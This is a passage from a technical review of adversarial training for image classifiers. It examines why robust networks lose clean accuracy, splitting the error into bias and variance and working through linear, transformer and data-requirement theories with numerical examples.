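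The reason the network fails to fit the training set also changes. In the plane, squares of opposite classes soon overlap as the radius grows. In 20 dimensions, two cubes overlap only if their centres are close in all 20 coordinates. At radius 0.4, the cubes around two random points overlap with probability 0.64²⁰, or about 0.00013. A training set of 200 has roughly 10,000 pairs from opposite classes, so we would expect about one overlap, and fewer once we allow for the empty slab. At smaller radii, overlap is seldom the reason the network fails to fit the cubes.

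CIFAR-10 resembles the 20-dimensional case. The largest radius in Yu and colleagues' experiments on photographs was 20/255, or 0.078. Yang and colleagues found that the cubes around training pictures of different classes stay apart up to a radius of 0.106. So a perfect robust fit still existed when the networks passed the interpolation threshold, but something about the network or its training made that fit too hard to find. The drawing of crowded squares doesn't show this kind of difficulty.

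### A variance peak without any bends

Yu and colleagues then ran a simulation with a linear classifier, whose boundary can't bend. They trained it with the adversarial logistic loss, under ℓ2 attacks with radii up to about 0.8.

The two classes form overlapping round clouds in 100 dimensions. An input of class y, which is +1 or −1, comes from a Gaussian centred on yv, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in every direction. The vector v has equal coordinates and length 1. There are 100 training points.

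As the radius grew, the variance rose, peaked at the robust interpolation threshold, and then fell, and the bias was larger than the variance. The same variance peak appeared when the number of points and the number of dimensions were both 10, 20, 50, 200 or 500. Since the boundary here is flat at every radius, a variance peak with a larger bias is not evidence that a boundary bends.

A flat boundary can vary greatly between samples in high dimensions because it has many directions in which to tilt. An example is an even simpler classifier, which takes its weights from the average of the training inputs after reversing the sign of those in class −1. With 100 training points in two dimensions, the boundaries from two separate samples typically differ by about 5 degrees. In 100 dimensions they differ by about 48 degrees, and the typical error rate is about 12%, compared with 7.7% for the best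 possible classifier. A two-dimensional drawing can't show this variance, because relatively few points are enough to determine a line's angle closely.

The peak may come from the length of the weights as much as from their direction. Suppose that every training point lies on the correct side of some flat surface, at least 0.7 away from it. A loss of 0.01 at each point requires a margin of about 4.6 after the attack. Without an attack, that takes weights of length 6.6. An attack of radius 0.5 leaves a distance of only 0.2, so the weights need a length of 23, and at radius 0.65 they need a length of 92. Longer weights magnify every difference between two samples. Above 0.7, no classifier fits all the attacked points on that sample, so very long weights raise the loss and training settles on shorter ones.

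Below the threshold, making the weights longer always reduces the adversarial loss, so no weights of finite length minimise it. Yu and colleagues define their classifier as the one that minimises this loss, so their results at small radii must depend partly on when the optimisation stopped.

#### What bias means in this model

The finding that bias dominates is less informative here than on photographs. The two clouds overlap, so even the best possible classifier is wrong 7.7% of the time and has an average logistic loss of about 0.19, which counts as bias at every radius. The variance peaks at only about 0.1 in the published plots, so bias would exceed the variance even if adversarial training added no bias. CIFAR-10 has no comparable overlap, and ordinary networks reach 99.5% accuracy on it.

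The rise in bias also needs careful interpretation. For this simulation, Yu and colleagues used the logistic version of the bias-variance decomposition, which averages the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. For a linear classifier, this is the same as averaging the weights, because the difference between the log-probabilities of the two classes is the score ⟨x, θ⟩, which is linear in θ. The bias is therefore the loss of a single linear classifier whose weights are the average over all training sets.

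In the cloud example, none of the 100 coordinates is special. Their average weights must all be equal, so the averaged classifier always points in the direction of v, which is the best possible direction. Its boundary is ideal at every attack radius and its error rate is always 7.7%. Only the length of its weights, and hence its confidence, can change:

| Length of the average weights | Error rate | Bias (logistic loss) |
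|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 7.7% | 0.24 |
| 4.1 (ideal) | 7.7% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 7.7% | 0.28 |

The rising bias in this simulation must therefore be a change in confidence, without any shared mistake about where the boundary lies. On photographs, however, adversarially trained networks also misclassify more clean images.

The table may also explain the one difference in how the bias behaved, which is that it rose from the start on photographs but dipped slightly at small radii in the linear simulation before rising. Yu and colleagues attribute the dip to the simplicity of the data, since a linear classifier is already the right kind for the task and a small attack doesn't push it towards a wrong boundary. The dip means that the averaged classifier's weights moved closer to the ideal length before shrinking well below it.

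#### A planted robust feature

Yu and colleagues tested whether the pattern depended on round clouds by adapting an example from Tsipras and colleagues in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The first of 100 coordinates equals the class with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. The other 99 are weak clues. Each averages 0.1 in the direction of the class, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The training set has 150 points.

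An ℓ2 attack of radius 0.8 can reduce the first coordinate from 1 to 0.2 but can't change its sign. The same attack on the other coordinates can remove about four fifths of their combined signal. Adversarial training should therefore make the classifier rely more on the first coordinate. The results matched those for the round clouds, including the variance peak at the threshold and the early dip in bias.

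Yu and colleagues describe the planted feature as the less accurate one because it reaches only 95% accuracy on its own. With their settings, however, the other 99 coordinates together reach only about 84%, because their signals add up to 9.9 and their combined noise has a standard deviation of 9.95. The best combination of all the coordinates reaches about 96%. Ignoring the 99 fragile coordinates therefore lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, so this simulation contains hardly any of the conflict that the original example was meant to illustrate.

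The two linear simulations show that a high-dimensional model can have a variance peak without bends in its boundary. They don't show that the variance peak in deep networks trained on photographs arises in the same way, because a deep network can differ from one training sample to another in many more ways, and some of those may well involve bends.

### Theory for high-dimensional networks

Unlike a linear classifier, which treats every input in the same way, modern image networks can select which parts of a picture to use. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much weight each patch gets. (This is a different Zhang from the one who proposed TRADES.) *Benign overfitting* means that a model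 fits its training set almost perfectly and still does well on new inputs.

As in Li and Li's model, one patch contains a signal that reveals the class and the others contain only random noise. The signal is a vector μ of length ‖μ‖. The network has one attention layer, which adjusts during training, followed by a fixed linear layer. The attacker can change each patch by an ℓ2 distance of at most τ. The effect depends on how τ compares with the signal:

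- **Small attacks**, up to about ‖μ‖/log $d_h$, where $d_h$ is the number of hidden dimensions in the attention layer, hardly disturb training. The network learns to pay attention to the signal patch, much as it does without an attack.
- **Moderate attacks**, from there up to about ‖μ‖, cancel the updates that would favour the signal. Attention stays spread almost evenly over all the patches, and the network behaves like a linear model.
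- **Large attacks**, of ‖μ‖ or more, defeat every classifier. Zhang and colleagues prove a robust error of at least 25%.

An attacker strong enough to move the signal patch by ‖μ‖ can set it to zero. The two classes then look identical, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy under this attack.

In the small and moderate regimes, they prove that the network can fit its attacked training set almost perfectly and also generalise. The ratio of signal to noise is SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d the number of values in a patch. For some constant C, and with probability at least 1 − 1/d over the training process,

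$$\text{clean error}\le e^{-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2},\qquad \text{robust error}\le e^{-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\right)^2}.$$

Suppose the exponent in the first bound is 20, which gives a clean error of at most two in a billion. An attack with half the length of the signal divides the exponent by four, so the bound on robust error is 0.7%. An attack with 80% of the signal's length reduces the exponent to 0.8, and the bound rises to 45%.

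The guarantees also require enough data. For small attacks, the number of training examples N multiplied by SNR² must exceed some constant. For moderate attacks, this product must be on the order of one divided by the target training loss, which is much larger. Training also takes longer, by a factor equal to the number of patches. So the collapse to a linear model is a case in which adversarial training provably simplifies a network, as in the rival explanation. With enough extra data and training time, though, the bound on clean error in this theory is the same as before.

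Zhang and colleagues trained the simplified network on artificial data with 2 to 22 training examples (N) and SNR values from 0.16 to 16. Clean and robust accuracy were high where N·SNR² was large and low where it was small, and the line between the two regions followed the predicted shape. They found the same pattern with more realistic transformers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, after adding noise to the images to control the SNR. The main attack in these experiments was only 5% as long as the signal, so the accuracy results mostly concern small attacks. They separately tested the predicted changes in attention at other attack radii.

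Earlier proofs cover simpler models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues showed in 2023 that adversarially trained linear classifiers can approach the best possible clean and robust errors when the inputs form two clouds and the attack is moderate. The logistic regression simulation has a similar setting, but the proof assumes that the distance between the clouds grows with the number of dimensions, whereas Yu and colleagues kept it fixed. Wang and colleagues extended the result to two-layer networks in 2024. That same year, Hao and Zhang reached a less favourable conclusion for regression with noisy targets. They found that fitting the noise makes the learned function steeper and raises its error under attack.

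The transformer theory does not predict the pattern that Yu and colleagues found on photographs. Its theorems bound total clean error and total robust error without dividing either into bias and variance. In the small and moderate regimes, the bound on clean error doesn't depend on the attack radius, whereas on CIFAR-10 the clean error grows steadily with it. If the clean error rate is close to zero, networks trained on different samples almost always predict the correct label, so they rarely share mistakes or disagree. To predict a variance peak, a theory would have to describe how much the learned function changes between training samples when the network can only just fit its attacked training set. These theorems assume enough signal and data to make those changes unimportant.

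## Where the bias comes from: data, pre-training, network size and labels

If most of the extra error is bias, networks trained on different images tend to get the same new images wrong. The cause could be too few training images, a network that is too small, the loss of features that an attacker can erase, or training labels that no longer fit the attacked images. Changing the training can help distinguish these causes. For example, more data should fix a shortage of data, but it can't bring back features that were lost because an attacker can erase them. Yu and colleagues made several such changes and measured bias and variance each time, while most of the other evidence concerns total error.

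### Extra pictures, a head start and wider networks

Yu and colleagues ran these comparisons on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with a wide 28-layer network. One change was to add unlabelled pictures. In this method, an ordinary network trained on the labelled pictures guesses labels for the extra ones, and the robust network then trains on both sets. Another change was pre-training, where the network starts from parameters that earlier adversarial training has already adjusted, instead of from random ones. They also varied the width of the network from 1 to 20 times a base size. The effects on clean test pictures were:

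| Change | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled pictures | falls | falls |
| Pre-training | falls | changes little |
| Wider network | falls at first, then barely changes | falls |

Combining extra images with pre-training lowered the bias more than either did alone. On adversarial examples, too, pre-training mainly lowered bias, while extra images lowered both bias and variance.

The width result is evidence against a simple shortage of capacity as the cause of the bias. If these networks were too narrow to represent the robust rule, the bias should have kept falling as they got wider. Yu and colleagues suggest that adding layers might reduce the bias more than adding width, because depth lowers bias in normally trained networks, but they did not test this under adversarial training.

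The other two results suggest that part of the bias comes from what the network can learn from its training pictures. But each network in a pair is trained on only half of the labelled pictures, so extra pictures may help more in this test than they would with the full training set. If both networks also receive the same extra pictures, that alone will make their predictions more similar and lower the estimated variance. Neither point explains why pre-training lowers the bias while leaving the variance almost unchanged. We would expect this result if 25,000 photographs are too few to learn certain robust features and pre-training supplies them.

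### How many examples robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument about data. It describes a task in which one training example is enough for high clean accuracy, but robust accuracy requires many more examples.

The class y is +1 or −1, and an input of that class comes from a Gaussian cloud centred on yθ, with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and σ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$. The learner takes the average of $y_i x_i$ over its n training examples and uses it as the weights of a linear classifier. We can follow the effect of n in four steps:

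1. The average equals θ plus noise, and the noise has variance σ²/n in each coordinate. The length of the weights is therefore about $\sqrt{d(1+\sigma^2/n)}$.
2. Measured perpendicular to the boundary, the centre of each cloud is about $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$ away from it.
3. An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can move an input towards the boundary by at most ε√d.
4. The classifier is robust if the distance in step 2 is comfortably larger than the one in step 3. When n is much smaller than σ², that requires n to be larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

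Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5, and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. Training on one example gives a clean error of about 0.004%, but an attack of radius 0.5 raises the error to almost 100%. With five examples, the error under this attack falls to about 44%, and with ten, to about 0.4%.

A cleverer learner can't avoid this requirement. To show this, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random and ask what n examples reveal about it. The best guess for θ is the average of $y_i x_i$ shrunk by a factor of n/(σ² + n). As far as the learner can tell, new inputs of class +1 are centred on this guess and those of class −1 on its opposite. If no coordinate of the guess is larger than ε, the attacker can shift both clouds to the origin, where they look the same. No classifier then does better than chance on average, however large the network and however good its training method. The theorem guarantees that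 this happens when

$$n\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d}.$$

The lower bound therefore also grows like √d, apart from the logarithm, but it is informative only in very high dimensions. With the example's values, $\sigma = d^{1/4}/2$ and a radius of 0.5, the formula exceeds one training example only when d reaches nearly four million.

The theorem is about robust error. Clean error in this task is close to zero from the start, so the theorem doesn't explain why adversarial training loses accuracy on unaltered pictures. It also doesn't obviously predict bias. Ten learners with one example each could average their weights and get the same classifier as one learner with ten examples. The error under attack comes from noise in the weights, which averaging removes, so it behaves like variance.

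Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, the networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to see clean accuracy level off well before robust accuracy did. Schmidt and colleagues did not split the networks' errors into bias and variance.

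The number of examples needed for robustness seems to depend on what the network has to learn for itself. In Schmidt and colleagues' second theoretical task, every coordinate is 1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's vote among weak clues. Linear learners again need many examples to be robust, but a learner that first rounds each coordinate needs only one. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and when Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed rounding-like layer at the front of the network, it needed far fewer MNIST pictures to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. Pre-training may help with photographs as the fixed layer helps with MNIST, by giving the network a useful first step that it would otherwise have to learn.

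### Correct extra points that raise the error

A shortage of data can also bias clean predictions, even when every attacked training example has the correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a staircase. The correct output is flat on each step and jumps at the edges, and most inputs come from a few of the steps. With a small training set, normal training fits a straight line that follows the overall slope of the stairs. The line misses the shape of the individual steps but stays close to the correct output throughout.

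Adding slightly shifted copies of each training point, all with correct outputs, forces the curve to be flat around each training point and still climb between them. The fitted curve is a cubic spline, the smoothest curve that passes through all the points. If the last training points lie on a flat step, the spline continues almost level past them and misses all the later steps, so the extra points improve the fit locally but make it worse overall.

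Raghunathan and colleagues reproduce the effect in a linear model with three inputs. Let the correct output be $x_1+x_3$, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. The learner uses the shortest weight vector that fits this example. Suppose new inputs have a variance of 1 in $x_1$ and 10 in $x_2$. An error in the second weight then adds ten times as much to the test loss as an equal error in the first.

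Let the permitted perturbation turn (0, 0, 1) into (1, 1, 0). The correct output is still 1, so this extra example is accurate. It tells the learner that the first two weights add up to 1, and the shortest solution divides the 1 equally between them:

| Training | Weights | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| With the extra example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 |
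| With the extra example, staying close to the first model's predictions | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 |

The second model has learned something true about $x_1$, but it has also learned a false dependence on $x_2$, which varies much more. If both inputs had a variance of 1, the same extra example would have reduced the error from 1 to 0.5. The example does harm because the learner's bias toward short weight vectors is mismatched to the inputs the model will be used on.

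This mechanism can operate even when the attacker has ordinary power, the labels are correct and the network has enough capacity. If every training set of a given size leaves the same directions uncovered, every learner fills them in the same way and makes the same mistake. That error is bias, although enough data would remove it. Part of the error is variance if the uncovered directions differ between training sets. Raghunathan and colleagues measure only the total error, without separating bias from variance.

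Their theory also keeps one part of the complex-boundary explanation. Error rises a lot only if the true function is more complex than the one normal training finds, meaning that its weight vector is longer. In the example, the squared length is 2 for the true weights and 1 for the first model's weights. The staircase is also more complex than the straight line. A complex true function can therefore raise the error, but it does so because the learner completes the rule wrongly.

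Raghunathan and colleagues varied the number of labelled training images from CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and normal training narrowed as the number grew. This is evidence against explanations in which the gap would persist with unlimited data, such as classes that overlap under attack or networks that can't represent the robust rule. The evidence is only suggestive, because a gap can shrink over the available range of data without reaching zero.

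#### Keeping close to an ordinary network

The last row of the table shows robust self-training, the remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues analyse, which adds unlabelled pictures as described above. In the linear model, the learner must still fit the original and perturbed examples, but among the weights that do, it picks those whose predictions on typical inputs differ least from the ordinary model's. Unlabelled data is enough for this because it shows which inputs vary most. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the result never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model.

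They tested the method on photographs with 500,000 unlabelled pictures. All the CIFAR-10 networks below had the same design, and robust accuracy is under a 20-step PGD attack of radius 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Normal, with unlabelled pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |
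| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Consistency only, with unlabelled pictures | 83.2% | 56.5% |

The unlabelled pictures raised the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network by 4.5 points. They also helped the normal network, but by less, so the gap between the two fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. The baseline figures for adversarial training match those that Mądry and colleagues published, so they may not come from a new run.

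The network in the last row saw the same unlabelled pictures, but its training required only that its answers on them stay the same under attack, not that they match the ordinary network's labels. Its clean accuracy was lower than that of plain adversarial training. The benefit in the other rows therefore seems to depend on the labels from an accurate ordinary network, not on the pictures alone. This makes the bias measurements of Yu and colleagues harder to interpret, because when unlabelled pictures lower the bias, the cause may be the larger number of pictures, the influence of the ordinary network, or both.

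Later networks add evidence that is harder to interpret. Bartoldson and colleagues used synthetic pictures to train the network that leads the RobustBench ranking, but it is also much larger than the earlier networks, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the extra pictures contributed.

Raghunathan and colleagues also found that training against the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and that self-training raised it to 95.8%. Requiring the same answer across a neighbourhood of each picture therefore does not always reduce clean accuracy. The effect depends on the neighbourhood, and perhaps on how well the network's design already suits it.

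### A robust rule that the data doesn't reveal

In the staircase example, a moderate amount of extra data would solve the problem. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that no fixed amount is enough for every task. For any training set size n, they construct a family of tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no learner can do noticeably better than chance under attack from n examples.

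The construction resembles Nakkiran's example of an easy but fragile feature. An input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates. The first d − 1 are random values of 1 or −1, and a table assigns a class to every combination of them. The last coordinate is tiny and has the same sign as the class. A normal classifier needs only the last coordinate, but once an attacker sets it to zero, the classifier needs the table.

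With 50,000 training examples, d is 23 and the table has about 4.2 million entries, of which the training set covers at most 1.2%. The entries are unrelated, so the rest can only be guessed, and the average error under attack is at least 49.4%. In Nakkiran's version, the class was hard to compute. Here, it would be easy to look up in the full table, but the training data contains only a small part of that table.

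Prach and Lampert also show that a training set whose size grows exponentially with the dimension is always enough for robust classification, provided that input values lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust at an ℓ∞ radius of δ. With $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples, a nearest-neighbour classifier has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at half that radius. For ten dimensions and δ = 0.25, this is about 39 million examples.

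The theorem bounds only the total error, and the split into bias and variance depends on how a learner treats the missing entries. If it always gives both classes a probability of one half, the squared bias for the correct class is 0.25 and the variance is zero. If it picks a class at random with full confidence each time, the squared bias and the variance are both 0.25. A shortage of data is therefore compatible with bias alone or with equal amounts of squared bias and variance.

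Photographs are far more regular than a random table, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where larger training sets reliably gave higher robust accuracy. They used networks whose output can never change faster than their input, which guarantees some robustness. These networks could fit the training set robustly, and could generalise well when robustness was not required. They performed poorly only when they had to generalise robustly, so the restricted design doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

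### When more data makes no difference or does harm

If the attacker is strong enough, extra data can make a robustly trained model worse on clean inputs. Min, Chen and Karbasi study this in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, using Gaussian data, a loss equal to minus the margin, and a fixed limit on the size of each weight.

With one input coordinate, we can solve the problem directly. Let the class averages be 1 and −1 and the standard deviation 2, and let m be the training average of the input times its class. The attack lowers the margin by ε for each unit of weight, so training gives the largest positive weight if m is above ε, the largest negative weight if m is below −ε, and zero otherwise.

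At a radius of 1.2, the attacker can move an input further than the distance from zero to its class average. With four examples, chance fluctuations still give a useful, positive weight in 42% of training sets. With 400 examples, m is almost always close to 1, so only 2% of training sets give a positive weight and nearly all the others give a weight of zero. The extra data makes the model worse on clean inputs because the learner detects more reliably that the feature doesn't survive the attack.

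The remaining error is nearly all bias, because almost every large training set leads to the same useless model. The training objective produces this bias, so more data can't reduce it. At a radius of 0.5, by contrast, the share of training sets that produce a positive weight rises from 69% with four examples to almost 100% with 400.

Min and colleagues also report an intermediate regime at radii just below the class average, where the loss falls, rises and then falls again as the training set grows. But in the direct solution, the loss can only fall at any radius below the class average, because more examples make a positive weight more likely and a negative one less likely. This part of their theorem may contain an error, at least for one coordinate. The strong regime doesn't depend on this part, and Min and colleagues find a similar strong regime in a two-dimensional task where they measure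 ordinary classification error.

They note that attacks in practice are usually weaker than the signal, so the strong regime may seldom apply to a whole image, though it could still apply to individual features.

### Features that an attacker can erase

Tsipras and colleagues proposed that robust networks are less accurate because they have to ignore useful features that small attacks can change. The planted-feature simulation in the previous section adapts their example. Their version has a stronger attack and enough weak clues for a classifier that uses them to be almost perfect on clean inputs. Each clue averages η in the direction of the class, and the robust coordinate matches the class in 95% of inputs, as in the simulation.

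An attack of radius 2η can shift the average of each weak clue from η to −η. The weak clues of an attacked class +1 input then look exactly like those of class −1, so only the robust coordinate still indicates the true class.

We can work out how severe the conflict is. Suppose a classifier makes clean errors on a fraction e of inputs. Take an attacked input of class +1 whose robust coordinate is correct. It looks like a clean input of class −1 whose robust coordinate is wrong. Such inputs make up only 5% of class −1, and an accurate classifier nearly always assigns them to class −1, trusting the weak clues over the robust coordinate. It therefore gets the attacked input wrong. Comparing the frequencies of the two cases, 95% and 5%, gives

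$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,e\;=\;19e .$$

A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs can have at most 19% accuracy on attacked ones, while a classifier that uses only the robust coordinate has 95% accuracy on both.

This explanation predicts that, once the attack is strong enough, every training set leads to a classifier that uses only the robust coordinate. All of these classifiers misclassify the same 5% of clean inputs, so their extra error is entirely bias and would remain even with unlimited data. At smaller attack radii, where only some of the weak clues are useful, different training sets might lead the network to keep different clues, which could account for some variance.

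Prach and Lampert report evidence that natural images contain features of this kind. They projected CIFAR-10 images onto directions that account for only a tiny share of the variation between images, and networks could still classify the projected images with high accuracy. A small attack can overwhelm the information in these directions, so a robust network can't use it.

The strict form of the theory, however, conflicts with two facts about photographs. People classify them accurately without using these tiny signals, and ordinary and robust accuracy both rise with extra pictures. A weaker form fits these facts better. Robust networks may lose the easiest features to learn and have to replace them with ones that take more data. This loss would explain why the error appears, and the size of the training set would determine how much of it remains. The weaker form would also explain why extra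 pictures and pre-training both lower the bias, though nobody has yet shown directly that the shared mistakes fall on pictures whose easy features are fragile.

### Labels that no longer fit the picture

Adversarial training assumes that the label stays correct everywhere inside the cube around a picture. The blurred critical points of Kienitz and colleagues and the invalid attacked pictures in Bartoldson and colleagues' human test suggest that this assumption can fail at large radii. If attacked training pictures are invalid as often as those test pictures, the network learns from thousands of doubtful labels.

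Whether such labels cause bias or variance depends on how consistent they are across training sets. In Yang, Yu and colleagues' experiments with normally trained networks, random wrong labels increased the variance because each network memorised different ones. Attacks may produce more consistent errors. Suppose that in every training set, three quarters of the pictures of a certain kind of blurred animal come from real dogs and one quarter from attacked cats. A network that learns these proportions gives "dog" a probability of 0.75 for a clean picture of such a dog. Its squared error is 0.125, all of it bias, because every training set leads to the same answer.

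Wrong labels could add to the bias at radii of 8/255 and beyond, but they are unlikely to explain how it starts. Yu and colleagues found that the bias on clean pictures was already rising at the smallest radii they tried, where attacked pictures look unchanged. The nearest of Kienitz and colleagues' critical points is an ℓ2 distance of 0.578 from its original picture. An attack that changes all 3,072 values by 2/255 moves a picture only 0.43, so it can't reach any of these points, although other unclear pictures might lie closer.

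### Training pictures that robust networks don't learn

Some training pictures are so hard for robust networks that every network of a given design fails on them. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained each of four designs on CIFAR-10 by six methods, with ten random starts per method. They stopped each run where its robust accuracy peaked, then counted the training pictures that all 60 networks got wrong or all 60 got right:

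| Network | Wrong in all 60 | Share of training set | Right in all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% | 19,385 |
| 18-layer residual network | 5,217 | 10.4% | 21,899 |
| Wide 28-layer network | 1,697 | 3.4% | 19,610 |
| Wide 34-layer network | 1,559 | 3.1% | 16,397 |

Larger networks failed on far fewer pictures, so most of these pictures are not just corrupt or mislabelled. Lee and Chung conclude that small networks can't represent the robust features that these pictures require. The deeper of the two wide networks has six more layers but failed on only 138 fewer pictures. Yu and colleagues found a similar diminishing return from added width, but on test pictures rather than training pictures.

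The failures shared by 60 networks look like bias, and the count shows that they don't depend on the random start or on which of the six methods was used. But all of the networks had the same training set, so the count can't show whether networks trained on other photographs would fail on photographs similar to these.

Lee and Chung study the effect of hard pictures using a two-layer network that can't detect one of two robust features. Each training example contains one of the features in one patch and random noise in the other patches. When every example contains the detectable feature, the network learns it through adversarial training and the robust test error approaches zero. When even a few examples contain the other feature, the network can lower its loss on them only by memorising their noise. An attacker can use the memorised noise against new inputs, including those with the detectable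 feature, and the robust error on these stays near 50% or higher.

Failing to detect a feature would cause the same mistakes in every network, which is bias, while the memorised noise differs between training sets and should cause variance. The theorem gives only the total robust error, not its split into bias and variance. Lee and Chung cite their earlier work, which links overfitting late in training to high variance under attack. This agrees with the finding that early stopping lowers variance.

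They then tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by replacing up to 20% of the easy training pictures with hard ones. Robust overfitting became more severe as the share of hard pictures grew. They also tried adversarial distillation, in which a network learns to match the probabilities of an already trained robust "teacher" instead of the fixed labels. A teacher that was unsure about the hard pictures prevented most of the overfitting, while a confident teacher did not. Averaged over five versions of distillation, the results were:

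| Teacher on the hard pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Fall in robust accuracy after its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| Unsure | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The teachers were different networks, so their confidence may not be the only reason for the difference. Even so, the unsure teacher almost eliminated robust overfitting and raised accuracy under attack by about ten points, but raised clean accuracy by less than one point. Memorising hard pictures therefore seems to add a lot to robust error but very little to the accuracy lost on unaltered pictures.
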